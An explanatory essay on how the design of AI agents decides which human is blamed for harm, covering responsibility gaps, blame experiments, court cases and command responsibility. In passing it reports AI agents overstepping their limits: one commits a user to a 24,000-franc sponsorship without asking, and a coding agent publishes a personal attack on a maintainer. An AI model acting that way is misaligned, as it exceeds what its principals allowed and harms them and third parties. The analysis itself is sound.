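# How the design of an AI agent decides which human can be blamed afterward

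## What it takes to blame a person for what an agent did

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions through other programs, such as sending an email, paying an invoice or deleting a file, with some freedom in how it reaches a goal. Companies now give agents work that clerks, programmers and assistants used to do, and some of it goes wrong. A clerk who pays the wrong supplier chose to make that payment, but when an agent makes it, perhaps no human chose it, or several people each chose a part of it. Who deserves blame depends on what each of them could do and could know at the time, and much of that depends on how somebody set the system up.

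### The people behind one action

Most agents combine a language model, tools and a coordinating program. The language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns text into more text. The tools are separate programs the agent can use, such as a payment service, a mailbox or a database. The coordinating program sends the model the goal and a description of the situation, gets back a proposed next step, calls the tool that performs it, and returns the result to the model for another round. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the decisive point in the coordinating program, because even a terrible suggestion from the model has no effect until that program acts on it. A program cannot pay damages, so this matters mainly for deciding which people can be blamed. Whoever wrote or configured the coordinating program had a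 chance to block the bad step, and that is often a different company from the one that trained the model.

Suppose a company's agent works through the week's invoices. An email announces that a supplier has changed banks, the agent updates the account number, and €40,000 goes to a fraudster. Behind this payment may stand:

- the user, who told the agent to clear the invoices
- the approver, who let the payment through at an approval gate (a point at which the agent must wait for a human)
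- the agent's named owner, the employee whom the company lists as answerable for it
- the manager, who decided that the accounts team would work this way and how many approvals each person handles in a day
- the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work; here it is also the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts
- the vendor, which built and sold the agent
- the developer of the model inside it

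These people and the software form the responsibility chain, the sequence that leads from an instruction to an outcome. In a small firm, one person may be the user, approver and owner. A position can also be empty. An owner may die while the agent keeps running, or hide behind anonymous shell companies, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out.

### Four things "responsible" can mean

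In the weakest sense, being responsible for an outcome means having helped cause it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, describes a scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, drops a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is also responsible in a second, moral sense, and deserves blame. Blame always requires some causal part in the outcome, but that condition is easy to meet, and everyone on the list above meets it.

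Legal responsibility means owing damages or facing punishment. For negligence, the most common basis for damages, American law generally requires a duty of care, a breach of it, proof that the breach caused the injury, a close enough connection between the two, and actual damage. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds that an AI system cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person, and that a deployer and a model developer will usually divide liability between themselves by contract. The law can also make a blameless party pay, as when an employer is liable for an employee's mistake.

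The fourth meaning of blame is discipline at work, which is probably the kind that most people who work with an agent will face first. An employer can often warn or dismiss someone for breaking an internal rule without asking whether a court would find negligence. The manager who decides on the warning may also have designed the workflow.

These meanings can easily point to different parties. In the payment case, the fraudster deserves most of the moral blame but is out of reach, the company bears the loss, and the approver gets the written warning.

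### Control, knowledge and proof

Philosophers since Aristotle have excused people who acted under compulsion or in ignorance. The two classic conditions for blame follow from these excuses. According to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), to be blamed for an action, a person must know the particular facts surrounding it and be able to decide freely among suitable alternatives.

Pleading ignorance or lack of choice does not always excuse a person. In *Designing Responsibility*, a study of blame in large organisations, Thompson (2017) rejects a plea of ignorance when the ignorance was itself negligent. An executive can be blamed for a mistake he did not foresee if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. "I had no choice" usually means that someone else limited the options, so the right response is to ask which options were realistic. An approver with three hundred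 payments to clear before lunch could have refused one of them, but she could not have studied them all. Thompson also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same anyway, because if it excused one person it would excuse each of the others in turn, and nobody would be responsible.

For an organisation to blame a person in practice, someone must also be able to prove afterward that the person had the control and the knowledge. Philosophers can skip this condition because their imagined cases come with the facts supplied. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to prove both.

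The approval screen in the payment case can affect all three conditions. If the agent pays first and notifies the approver later, she has no control. If the screen holds the payment but shows only the supplier's name and the amount, she has control but doesn't know that the bank details changed yesterday. If four clerks share one login, she may have had both control and knowledge, but nobody can prove that she was the one who clicked. If the screen holds the payment, shows the new account number beside the old one, records her own login and gives her time to read it, all three conditions are met and it would be fair to blame her for a careless click.

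### The right person, the wrong person or nobody

Ideally, the evidence leads to the person who had control and knowledge. This can fail in two ways.

Blame can land on somebody who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the press reported human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging pipe that started the accident.

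Her account of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, bears more directly on the design of agents. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that definition the software had not failed, so only the pilots could be at fault. A vendor can get the same effect with a contract term that counts the agent as performing as specified whenever a human approves its actions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a hospital example in which a chatbot recommends a harmful drug and the blame falls on the nurse whose job has become catching its errors.

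Elish does not think this always happens. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and by the time the story became public, investigators had spent months tracing it to software. Her evidence is a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, which is enough to show that the pattern exists but gives little indication of how often it occurs.

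The other bad result is that nobody meets the conditions for blame. Matthias argues that an operating manual traditionally divides blame between the manufacturer and the operator. The manufacturer uses it to specify what the machine will do, which transfers control to the operator. She is at fault if she burns her house down with a candle, but the manufacturer is at fault if the candle explodes. This division no longer works when a machine changes its own rules while in use. In his example, a lift that learns from traffic in the building strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, seriously damaging a deal. The operator gave no such command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it. A responsibility gap is a harm like this one, for which no person meets the conditions for blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, whose users, developers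 and deployers all lack complete control over what the agents do.

When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. The handbook chapter distinguishes it from a responsibility gap. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, a crew member had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were to blame, and the difficulty was working out how much each was to blame. The distinction is right in principle, though the victim of an agent's mistake may not notice it. Blame is harder to apportion when agents trigger one another's actions, because responsibility then spreads across owners, users and system designers, as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes.

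Thompson's own remedy is to give specific people, in advance, the duty to oversee the organisation's design and correct its defects. If they neglect that duty, it is clear whom to blame, even for a disaster that many people contributed to. He concedes that this, ironically, increases the number of people involved.

### Philosophers who deny the gap

Some philosophers think Matthias asks for too much control. The handbook chapter describes a driver who knows he has epilepsy, drives anyway, has a seizure and injures a cyclist. He had no control at the moment of the crash, but most people would still hold him responsible because he knew the risk and chose to drive. On this view, a person who deploys an autonomous system is in the same position as the driver when he decided to drive. Others reach a similar conclusion by applying ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness, which they think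 cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps.

The chapter concedes that a responsibility gap may remain if nobody could or should have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. For agents in ordinary business this exception looks narrow, since wrong payments and deleted databases are familiar kinds of accident. A bigger weakness is that the argument works against whoever decided to use the agent, and an approver or a junior user often had no part in that decision, which makes them more like passengers in the epileptic's car.

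In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) try to close the responsibility gap by separating blame from answerability, the duty to explain and justify. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. She cannot review each message, but she can set rules beforehand and inspect the record afterward. If the agent quietly declines a student's requests for supervision all week, she owes that student an answer, even if her rules were reasonable and she could not have foreseen the problem. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If her rules were sound and the software failed to follow them, the provider must answer too. Because both can owe a full answer for the same harm, Baum and colleagues expect an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

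This guarantees that someone has to explain what the agent did, but leaves open who bears the loss. The account also covers only one principal supervising her own agents. It excludes cases with several principals or interacting agents, where having many contributors makes blame hardest to assign.

### How people actually divide the blame

Managers, journalists and jurors will judge blame by intuition, whatever philosophers conclude, and several experiments from 2026 measured those intuitions. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people in Britain and the United States a story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts. In their second study, about 160 participants each read one of three versions. In the first, the user ordered the AI to get money by breaking into the accounts. In the second, he asked it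 only to "generate money quickly". In the third, he mentioned his political ambitions, and the AI set itself the goal of raising money. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100.

| What the user fixed | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Goal only | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Neither | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

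Nearly all the change in blame came from giving the AI freedom over the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Most agents at work choose the means but not the goal, because people use them to work out how to do a task.

Further studies changed the parties in the scenario. When the AI gave the vague instruction and a human decided to hack the bank, the human's causal rating rose to about 92 and the AI's fell below 30, so people judge the two differently in the same role. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. Describing the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plan, cut the user's causal rating in the goal-only version from 51 to 25, although he had done the same thing. How an incident report divides the software into components may therefore affect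 how guilty the human looks.

Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because people still held humans causally responsible. That conclusion seems premature. The gap is a claim about who deserves blame, and a moral crumple zone would also produce high ratings for humans.

Their stories also stated exactly who chose what. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) left that unclear. Across four studies with about 1,800 people, a two-member team at a bank made a harmful error in handling loans, with no indication of which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. This held even when they imagined themselves as the human. The data fitted the explanation that people saw the AI as less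 autonomous. The two sets of results are compatible, and together they suggest that people are more likely to blame the human when there is no record of who chose the harmful step, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

Better design may not protect the operator either. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes two experiments with 780 people in which an AI system misjudges an emergency patient, who dies. Participants rated the nurse much the same whether she had to authorise each decision or could step in when necessary. Her rating differed sharply only when she had no part in the decision. In the second experiment, some participants read about a system that failed basic requirements for human control. The blame they assigned to the hospital's IT staff and board differed significantly from what other participants assigned, but the blame they assigned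 to the nurse did not.

Nguyen and colleagues studied where people put blame when they can't put it on the software. They had 199 mock jurors divide fault for accidents, one of them a loss of business data, among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. Of those who passed a comprehension check, 36% gave the AI some fault. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot bear fault and asked for a new division. If the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share, 73% of the divisions that had blamed the AI fell short, because some of that share went to the user or the victim. Scaling up everyone's earlier percentages would account for many of these, but in 27% the user or victim gained more than that. One juror first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45% and lowered the deployer's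 to 30%.

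## Whom courts have held responsible so far

Courts have decided only a few cases about harm from AI systems, and most of those systems wrote text or ranked people instead of acting through tools. The cases are still useful to agent designers because each result depended on an identifiable feature of the system, such as whose website it appeared on or who signed its output.

### Companies whose software speaks for them

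After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims made after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken the reasonable care it owed its customer to ensure its statements were accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

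Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that the passenger, Moffatt, had no reason to check one page against another. Moffatt could prove what the chatbot had told him because he had kept a screenshot. The decision binds no other court, but it shows that a deployer gains little by treating its software as a separate party.

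A German court went further in a judgment dated 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishing companies to subscription scams that other businesses ran. German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to falsehoods in its results, so the operator has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google relied on this rule and argued that the publishers' complaints had not shown an obvious violation. Munich Regional Court I (2026) held Google directly liable because the overviews were Google's own content.

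The court held Google liable because its software composed an answer. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that the overview restructured its sources into a new account and made claims that none of them contained. The court also thought that search engines have a lighter duty because people need them to navigate the web. Links already meet that need, so the same reasoning does not cover a summary added on top of them. Google replied that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, the judges found that the text read as a self-contained statement and gave no sign of being unreliable.

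By the same reasoning, a company whose agent forwards a supplier's terms unchanged may be safer than one whose agent summarises them. The judgment is only a preliminary order to stop repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and German law allows such an order without proof that anyone was careless. Google said it would appeal. Vetrugno lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that point the same way, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, refused a perfume maker an injunction over AI-generated content about imitation scents. That claim was based on trademark and competition law, so the two rulings do not directly conflict.

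### A vendor that takes over part of the decision

In both cases, the company that offered the system to the public was held responsible for it. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a vendor can be liable for what its customers do with its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

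American laws against job discrimination cover employers and "any agent" of an employer, meaning a person or company that acts on the employer's behalf and under its control. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in Northern California, dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency but let him argue that it was the employers' legal agent, the law firm Seyfarth reports. She relied on his allegation that the software did more than apply each employer's criteria "in a rote way" because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) draws the same line between a vendor that scores applicants, which takes part in the decision, and one that supplies a database without scores, which only provides a tool.

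This theory is open to challenge because a legal agent must be subject to the principal's control, and employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang replies that under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, a right to control is enough even if the principal never uses it. Employers can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results or override a rejection. Chang also thinks the theory will survive the federal government's withdrawal of its guidance on AI in hiring, because it rests on the ordinary legal meaning of the word "agent" in the statute.

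Workday now cites those same switches in its defence. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November 2026 in which Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions. Workday argues that a court could judge its role only job by job, because each customer turns on and configures the features, and recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. An employer's freedom to configure the software is consistent with Chang's argument, since a legal agent's principal is supposed to have such powers, but it makes it harder for thousands of applicants to sue together.

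No court has yet found that Workday discriminated or that it was anyone's legal agent. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants with age claims to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. A ruling in June 2026 allowed further legal theories to proceed. According to the law firm FMG Law, one is that the software may rely on signs, such as gaps in employment, that correlate with disability. Workday now wants Lin to break up the age group and refuse the wider classes, and she will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. The case may therefore depend on whether anyone recorded which applications the software scored.

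### Lawyers who sign what a machine wrote

Courts have been quickest to blame a human who signed the document in question. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it made up court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the decisions it cited. The lawyers kept defending the cases after the other side could not find them. In June 2023 the judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

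The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help. He punished the lawyers because, under a federal rule, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into it. The signature resembles an approval gate with a legal duty to check. It is fairer than most such gates because a lawyer can look up every citation and can refuse to sign. The approver with three hundred payments to clear doesn't have that chance to check, and usually has no comparable duty to a court.

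Later sanctions involved several people who had handled the same text. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer who had added invented cases with his firm's AI tool paid $3,000. Two colleagues whose signatures were also on the motion, and who had not checked it, paid $1,000 each. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm generated an outline with AI and sent it to a second firm without saying he had used AI, which would have given the second firm reason to be suspicious. The second firm's lawyers built the outline into a brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. A court-appointed official ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000 and declined to punish individual lawyers.

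### Rules made for human helpers

Older rules about people who act for others underlie these cases. An employer is liable for its employees' actions only when they act in the course of their work. If a delivery driver stops for coffee on his route, lawyers call it a detour, and the employer still pays for a crash. If he drives to another town to see a friend, they call it a frolic, and he must pay for a crash himself. A client who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods.

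These rules do not fit software well. Each releases one party partly because the injured person can sue another, the driver or the contractor, but nobody can sue a program. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated. The Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot in a similar way.

Apparent authority and ratification matter more when an agent makes promises. Under apparent authority, a business must honour a deal that its representative had no permission to make if the business itself led the other side to reasonably believe he had permission. Suppose the invoice agent writes to suppliers from the company's purchasing address and signs as "Procurement Manager". A supplier who accepts its order has a good argument that the company made the agent appear authorised to place it. The argument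 is much weaker if every message states that software wrote it and that orders above €500 need a named employee's confirmation. The doctrine developed around human representatives, but nearly every American state has adopted a law that allows software to form a contract even if no human reviewed the terms.

A principal who learns the material facts of an unauthorised deal and then accepts it, in words or by conduct, has ratified it and is in the same position as if he had authorised it from the start. If an agent orders two hundred chairs without permission and the company, knowing this, puts them in its offices, the company owes the price. Silence sometimes counts as acceptance too, so a daily report of the agent's commitments gives the owner a chance to object but also makes it harder for the owner to deny knowing about them.

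Negligence, unlike the other rules, requires fault. To decide whether the deployer was at fault, a court would ask whether a careful company would have given the agent that task and those permissions with so little supervision. Negligence is the most adaptable of these doctrines, and it makes design choices such as spending limits directly relevant.

### California closes one defence

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Connecticut has a narrower rule, in force since October 2026, which stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

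AB 316 does not make anybody liable, so the injured person must still prove negligence or some other ground for a claim. Defendants may still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, or argue that somebody else was at fault. The law therefore leaves open how to divide responsibility among the user, the deployer, the vendor and the model's developer.

It may also put more blame on the human closest to the action. A vendor can no longer blame the agent in court, but it can point out that the approver clicked "allow". Lawyers defending a client have a stronger motive to shift blame this way than the mock jurors Nguyen and colleagues studied.

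### Sorting cases by who planned the harmful step

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a way to make the division that AB 316 leaves open. The proposal borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their plans mesh, so that each person's plan includes the other's part. Yao does not claim that software can share a plan in this sense. Agents imitate a cooperating partner well enough for users to rely on them, and harm arises where the imitation breaks down. The scheme has three categories:

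- **Pure tool use.** The human directs each step and decides what to do with the output. Ordinary law on defective products and missing warnings applies.
- **Joint planning.** Either the human sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the AI recommends something and the human carries it out. For the first arrangement Yao adapts the rule on independent contractors. For the second, as in *Mata*, Yao uses the rule for professionals who consult a specialist: they must question the advice, but the developer shares or takes over the liability if its product hid how uncertain the advice was.
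- **Autonomous drift.** The agent pursues something that no human asked for. Yao's example is a companion chatbot that gradually steers a vulnerable user toward self-harm. Yao treats this as a frolic, which releases the user and makes the developer strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for a defective design.

A court would classify only the step that did the harm. Its main evidence would be the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, outputs, tool calls and approvals. The court would use the log to establish whether a human had set a goal, whether a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls led from that goal to the harmful step, and whether the step fell within the agent's permissions. It would also check whether the agent had crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or legally binding. The step would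 count as joint planning if the chain existed, even if the step was unauthorised, and as drift if it did not.

Different parts of one incident can fall into different categories. In February 2026 a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. Its operator had told it to find bugs, blog, and respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Those instructions were joint planning, but Yao places the writing of the attack closer to drift because nothing in them called for it.

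### The agent that went to Davos

Yao's best example is an incident the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

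Heyneman had set a goal, and sponsoring an event is a recognisable way of getting into it. If the log shows that the agent moved from contacts to negotiation to sponsorship, the case is joint planning, even though he never authorised the payment. The agent also crossed a high-risk boundary by committing him to a large sum without asking. Yao then applies the contractor rule. Heyneman specified a result but not the means, so a general request for meetings should not make him answerable for a five-figure commitment. Liability shifts toward the developer, tool provider or deployer if the system had no spending cap and no approval gate for such deals. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

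This seems a sensible division between a user and the company that supplied his agent, but it does not settle whether the Swiss businessman had a contract. That depends on apparent authority, which in turn depends on whose address the agent wrote from, whether it disclosed that it was software, and what Heyneman had done to suggest that it could commit him. No court had to decide. The organisers controlled entry to the conference, which gave them leverage without a judgment.

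By default, the contractor rule also favours users who give less thought to their instructions. A manager who tells an agent to "sort out the suppliers" controls its methods less than one who writes two pages of limits, so under this rule she would be responsible for less. Yao can reply that granting broad autonomy may itself be negligent, but that helps mainly in flagrant cases.

A more serious problem is that the developer or deployer who is likely to be sued usually controls the log, as Yao acknowledges. Yao argues that courts should hold missing, altered or selectively kept records against whoever controlled them. Judges already do this with destroyed documents, and it should work when the log has a visible gap. It works less well when the log is intact but its designer never set it up to record the decisive fact, such as what an approver saw on the screen, because the defendant can call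 that an ordinary engineering choice.

Even with a complete log, a court may not be able to sort the cases reliably. The model writes the subgoals stated in the log, and it can describe almost any step as serving the user's goal. A court that took those descriptions at face value would find joint planning in nearly every case and would rarely impose on the developer the strict liability that Yao reserves for drift. Tool calls are better evidence because they record what the agent did, but they don't show why. Yao has not yet tested the scheme against the outcomes of real cases.

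### Between the principal and the reviewer

As of early December 2026, no published decision appears to have divided responsibility between an AI agent's principal and the human who reviewed its actions. *Moffatt* and the Munich case involved no reviewer. The judge in *Mata* made the firm and its lawyers liable together for a single sum, so he did not have to decide each one's share. *Mobley* comes closer, because Workday points to the recruiters who made the final decisions, but the employers are not defendants. *Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns whether a shopping agent may enter Amazon's site.

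The nearest precedents involve cars. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury assigned a third of the fault for a fatal crash to the carmaker and the rest to the driver, who was supposed to be supervising the car. After Uber's fatal test-car crash in 2018, the safety driver pleaded guilty and prosecutors did not charge the company.

The case law has this gap because most reviewers are employees, and an injured outsider can sue their employer without establishing whether the agent's setup or the reviewer's click was at fault. The company then settles that question through internal discipline, which courts don't publish. A court is more likely to decide that question when the reviewer works for a different firm, such as a contractor that supplies people to approve agents' actions, and the two companies dispute who should bear the loss.

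## When a superior answers for what others did

In the invoice example, the manager decided that the accounts team would use an agent and how many payments each approver would clear, but on the day she gave no instructions and approved nothing. Judges have examined the responsibility of people in her position most closely in war crimes trials, where the defendant is often a general who was far from the killing.

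The doctrine of command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that he could have prevented or punished but did not. It covers war crimes and similar offences, so a prosecutor could not use it over a misdirected payment. It is still worth borrowing from, because over eighty years of trials courts have had to specify what power and information a superior must have had to be blamed for something he neither did nor ordered.

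### From Yamashita to Article 28

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines when its soldiers massacred civilians and prisoners near the end of the Second World War. Prosecutors charged him with failing to control them. A US military commission convicted him on 7 December 1945 and the US Army executed him the following February, according to the International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer*. The US Supreme Court had refused to intervene, holding in a ruling published by Justia that a commander must take appropriate measures "within his power" to control his troops. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and were now judging him by the disorder they had caused. The commission never made clear whether he knew about the massacres or had failed to find out.

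The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY, 1998) set a more precise test in a case about the Čelebići prison camp, where guards had killed and abused Bosnian Serb detainees. A superior had to have effective control, which the tribunal defined as "the material ability to prevent and punish" the offences. He could have that ability without formal rank. He also had to know of the crimes or have specific information that called for further inquiry. The law could not require him to do the impossible.

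The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains the rule in its Article 28. Prosecutors must prove three things about the superior:

- effective control over the people who committed the crimes
- knowledge of the crimes, or a culpable failure to know
- failure to do what was necessary, reasonable and possible to stop the crimes, punish them or report them to the authorities

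The standard of knowledge depends on whether the superior is military or civilian. A military commander is liable if he knew or, in the circumstances, should have known about the crimes. A civilian superior is liable only if he knew or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes, and the crimes must have concerned activities under his effective responsibility and control. An officer who never asked for reports may therefore be guilty where a civilian who did the same is not. A company manager looks more like the civilian, but her employer will probably judge her by the military standard, because employers often discipline managers for problems they should have known about.

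### How distance helped to acquit Bemba

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the MLC, a Congolese political party with its own army. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to help its president put down a rebellion, and over the next four and a half months some of them murdered, raped and looted. The ICC convicted him in 2016, but in *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), three of the five appeal judges voted to acquit him.

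The majority left open whether Bemba had controlled the troops or known about the crimes. It acquitted him because the trial judges had not properly established that his response fell short. He had set up an inquiry, held a court-martial, addressed his troops and written to the UN's representative in the country. The trial judges called these measures grossly inadequate, but the majority thought the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for a "remote commander" to investigate on foreign soil, where his investigators had to work with local officials.

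The majority also set rules that would suit any review after the fact. A court must identify the particular step that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken with the means available at the time. It may not just compare the crimes with a list of everything the commander might have done. He may weigh the drawbacks of each measure and choose the least disruptive one that he can reasonably expect to work. If he set up an independent inquiry, a court can blame him for its failings only if they were serious, he knew about them, they could be corrected, and he had the authority to correct them.

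Two judges would have upheld Bemba's conviction. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański* calls the supposed limits on his power to investigate "entirely speculative". Two of his own missions had worked inside the Central African Republic at the height of the fighting. The majority relied on a witness's statement that one inquiry included local members, but the dissenters thought this showed how Bemba could overcome any such limits. They also objected that the majority had overturned findings from a trial with 77 witnesses and 733 pieces of evidence after looking at a handful of items. They added that the majority had criticised the trial judges for not saying what Bemba should have done, but had not worked that out itself.

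Outside opinion was also divided. A contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* wrote that the majority had set the bar for commanders "quite low". Amnesty International's *making sense of command responsibility* called the reasoning about remote command incomplete, but also identified serious problems in the trial judges' analysis.

The dissent seems stronger on the facts, since the superior had already sent investigators across the border and can hardly claim that it stopped him. The majority's demand for one concrete missing step is still a good rule. After an agent has paid a fraudster, anybody can list many safeguards that the manager might have installed. The reviewer should have to name one that was possible within her budget and permissions and that a careful manager would have installed.

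Distance is a more troubling excuse in a company than in a war. Bemba's troops were abroad because the fighting was there, but a manager may be remote from her agent because she, or someone above her, bought a service that nobody in the company can inspect. If distance were always an excuse, firms would have a reason to buy more services they can't inspect.

### Could she have stopped it?

A manager had effective control over an agent if she could in practice have halted it. A stop control that she can reach and that also catches queued payments is good evidence of this, and so is the power to revoke the agent's access to the bank account. Being listed as the agent's owner in the company's register is poor evidence, because she may be unable to stop the agent if only the IT department can open the vendor's console and the bank login belongs to the treasury team.

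The Čelebići judges faced similar confusion over who had authority. Prosecutors said that Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated forces in the area and later commanded a tactical group, had authority over the camp. According to an ICTY summary of the appeal, the tribunal acquitted him because he lacked sufficient command and control over the camp and its guards, and convicted Zdravko Mucić as the camp's actual commander. The prosecution argued on appeal that influence should be enough, but the judges disagreed, according to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal. A manager who can change an AI agent only by emailing the vendor to ask has this kind of influence.

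A person can also have control without the formal power to give orders. After the Second World War, a French military court convicted directors of the Roechling steelworks over the abuse of forced labourers, although the secret police ran the punishment camp and took no orders from them. The court found that the directors had enough authority to get the treatment improved. By the same logic, a manager with no administrator rights may have effective control of an agent if IT switches it off within a minute whenever she asks.

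A stop button gives a superior control over a payment only if she has time to press it. If the agent pays two seconds after reading an email, she may be able to stop the next payment, but she can't stop that one. She could only have controlled it beforehand, for example by setting a spending cap or requiring a delay after any change of bank details. An investigator who finds a working stop button should therefore check whether she ever had time to press it.

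What a superior must do to control others depends on rank. Two judges in the *Bemba* majority, Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison, wrote in a separate opinion for the ICC (2018) that nobody can effectively control thousands of soldiers individually. They described a senior commander's main job as making sure that the officers directly below can control their own troops, and supporting or replacing those who can't. By that standard, an executive with forty agent owners under her would answer for leaving an agent with an owner who had no time to supervise it, but not for each wrong payment. The judges also warned against reflexively convicting the most senior person. The opposite habit, always blaming the most junior person, is common in accident reports.

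### What had she been told?

Alerts and reports are the usual evidence of a superior's knowledge. Under the ICTY standard, the information only has to show a need to look further, not prove that anything went wrong. An alert that a supplier's bank details changed an hour before a large payment would qualify, and so would a weekly report listing three complaints from unpaid suppliers. Where direct proof is missing, judges may infer knowledge from circumstances such as the number of offences, how long they went on and where the commander was at the time. A manager who sat beside the team that handled those complaints would find it hard to claim not to have known about them.

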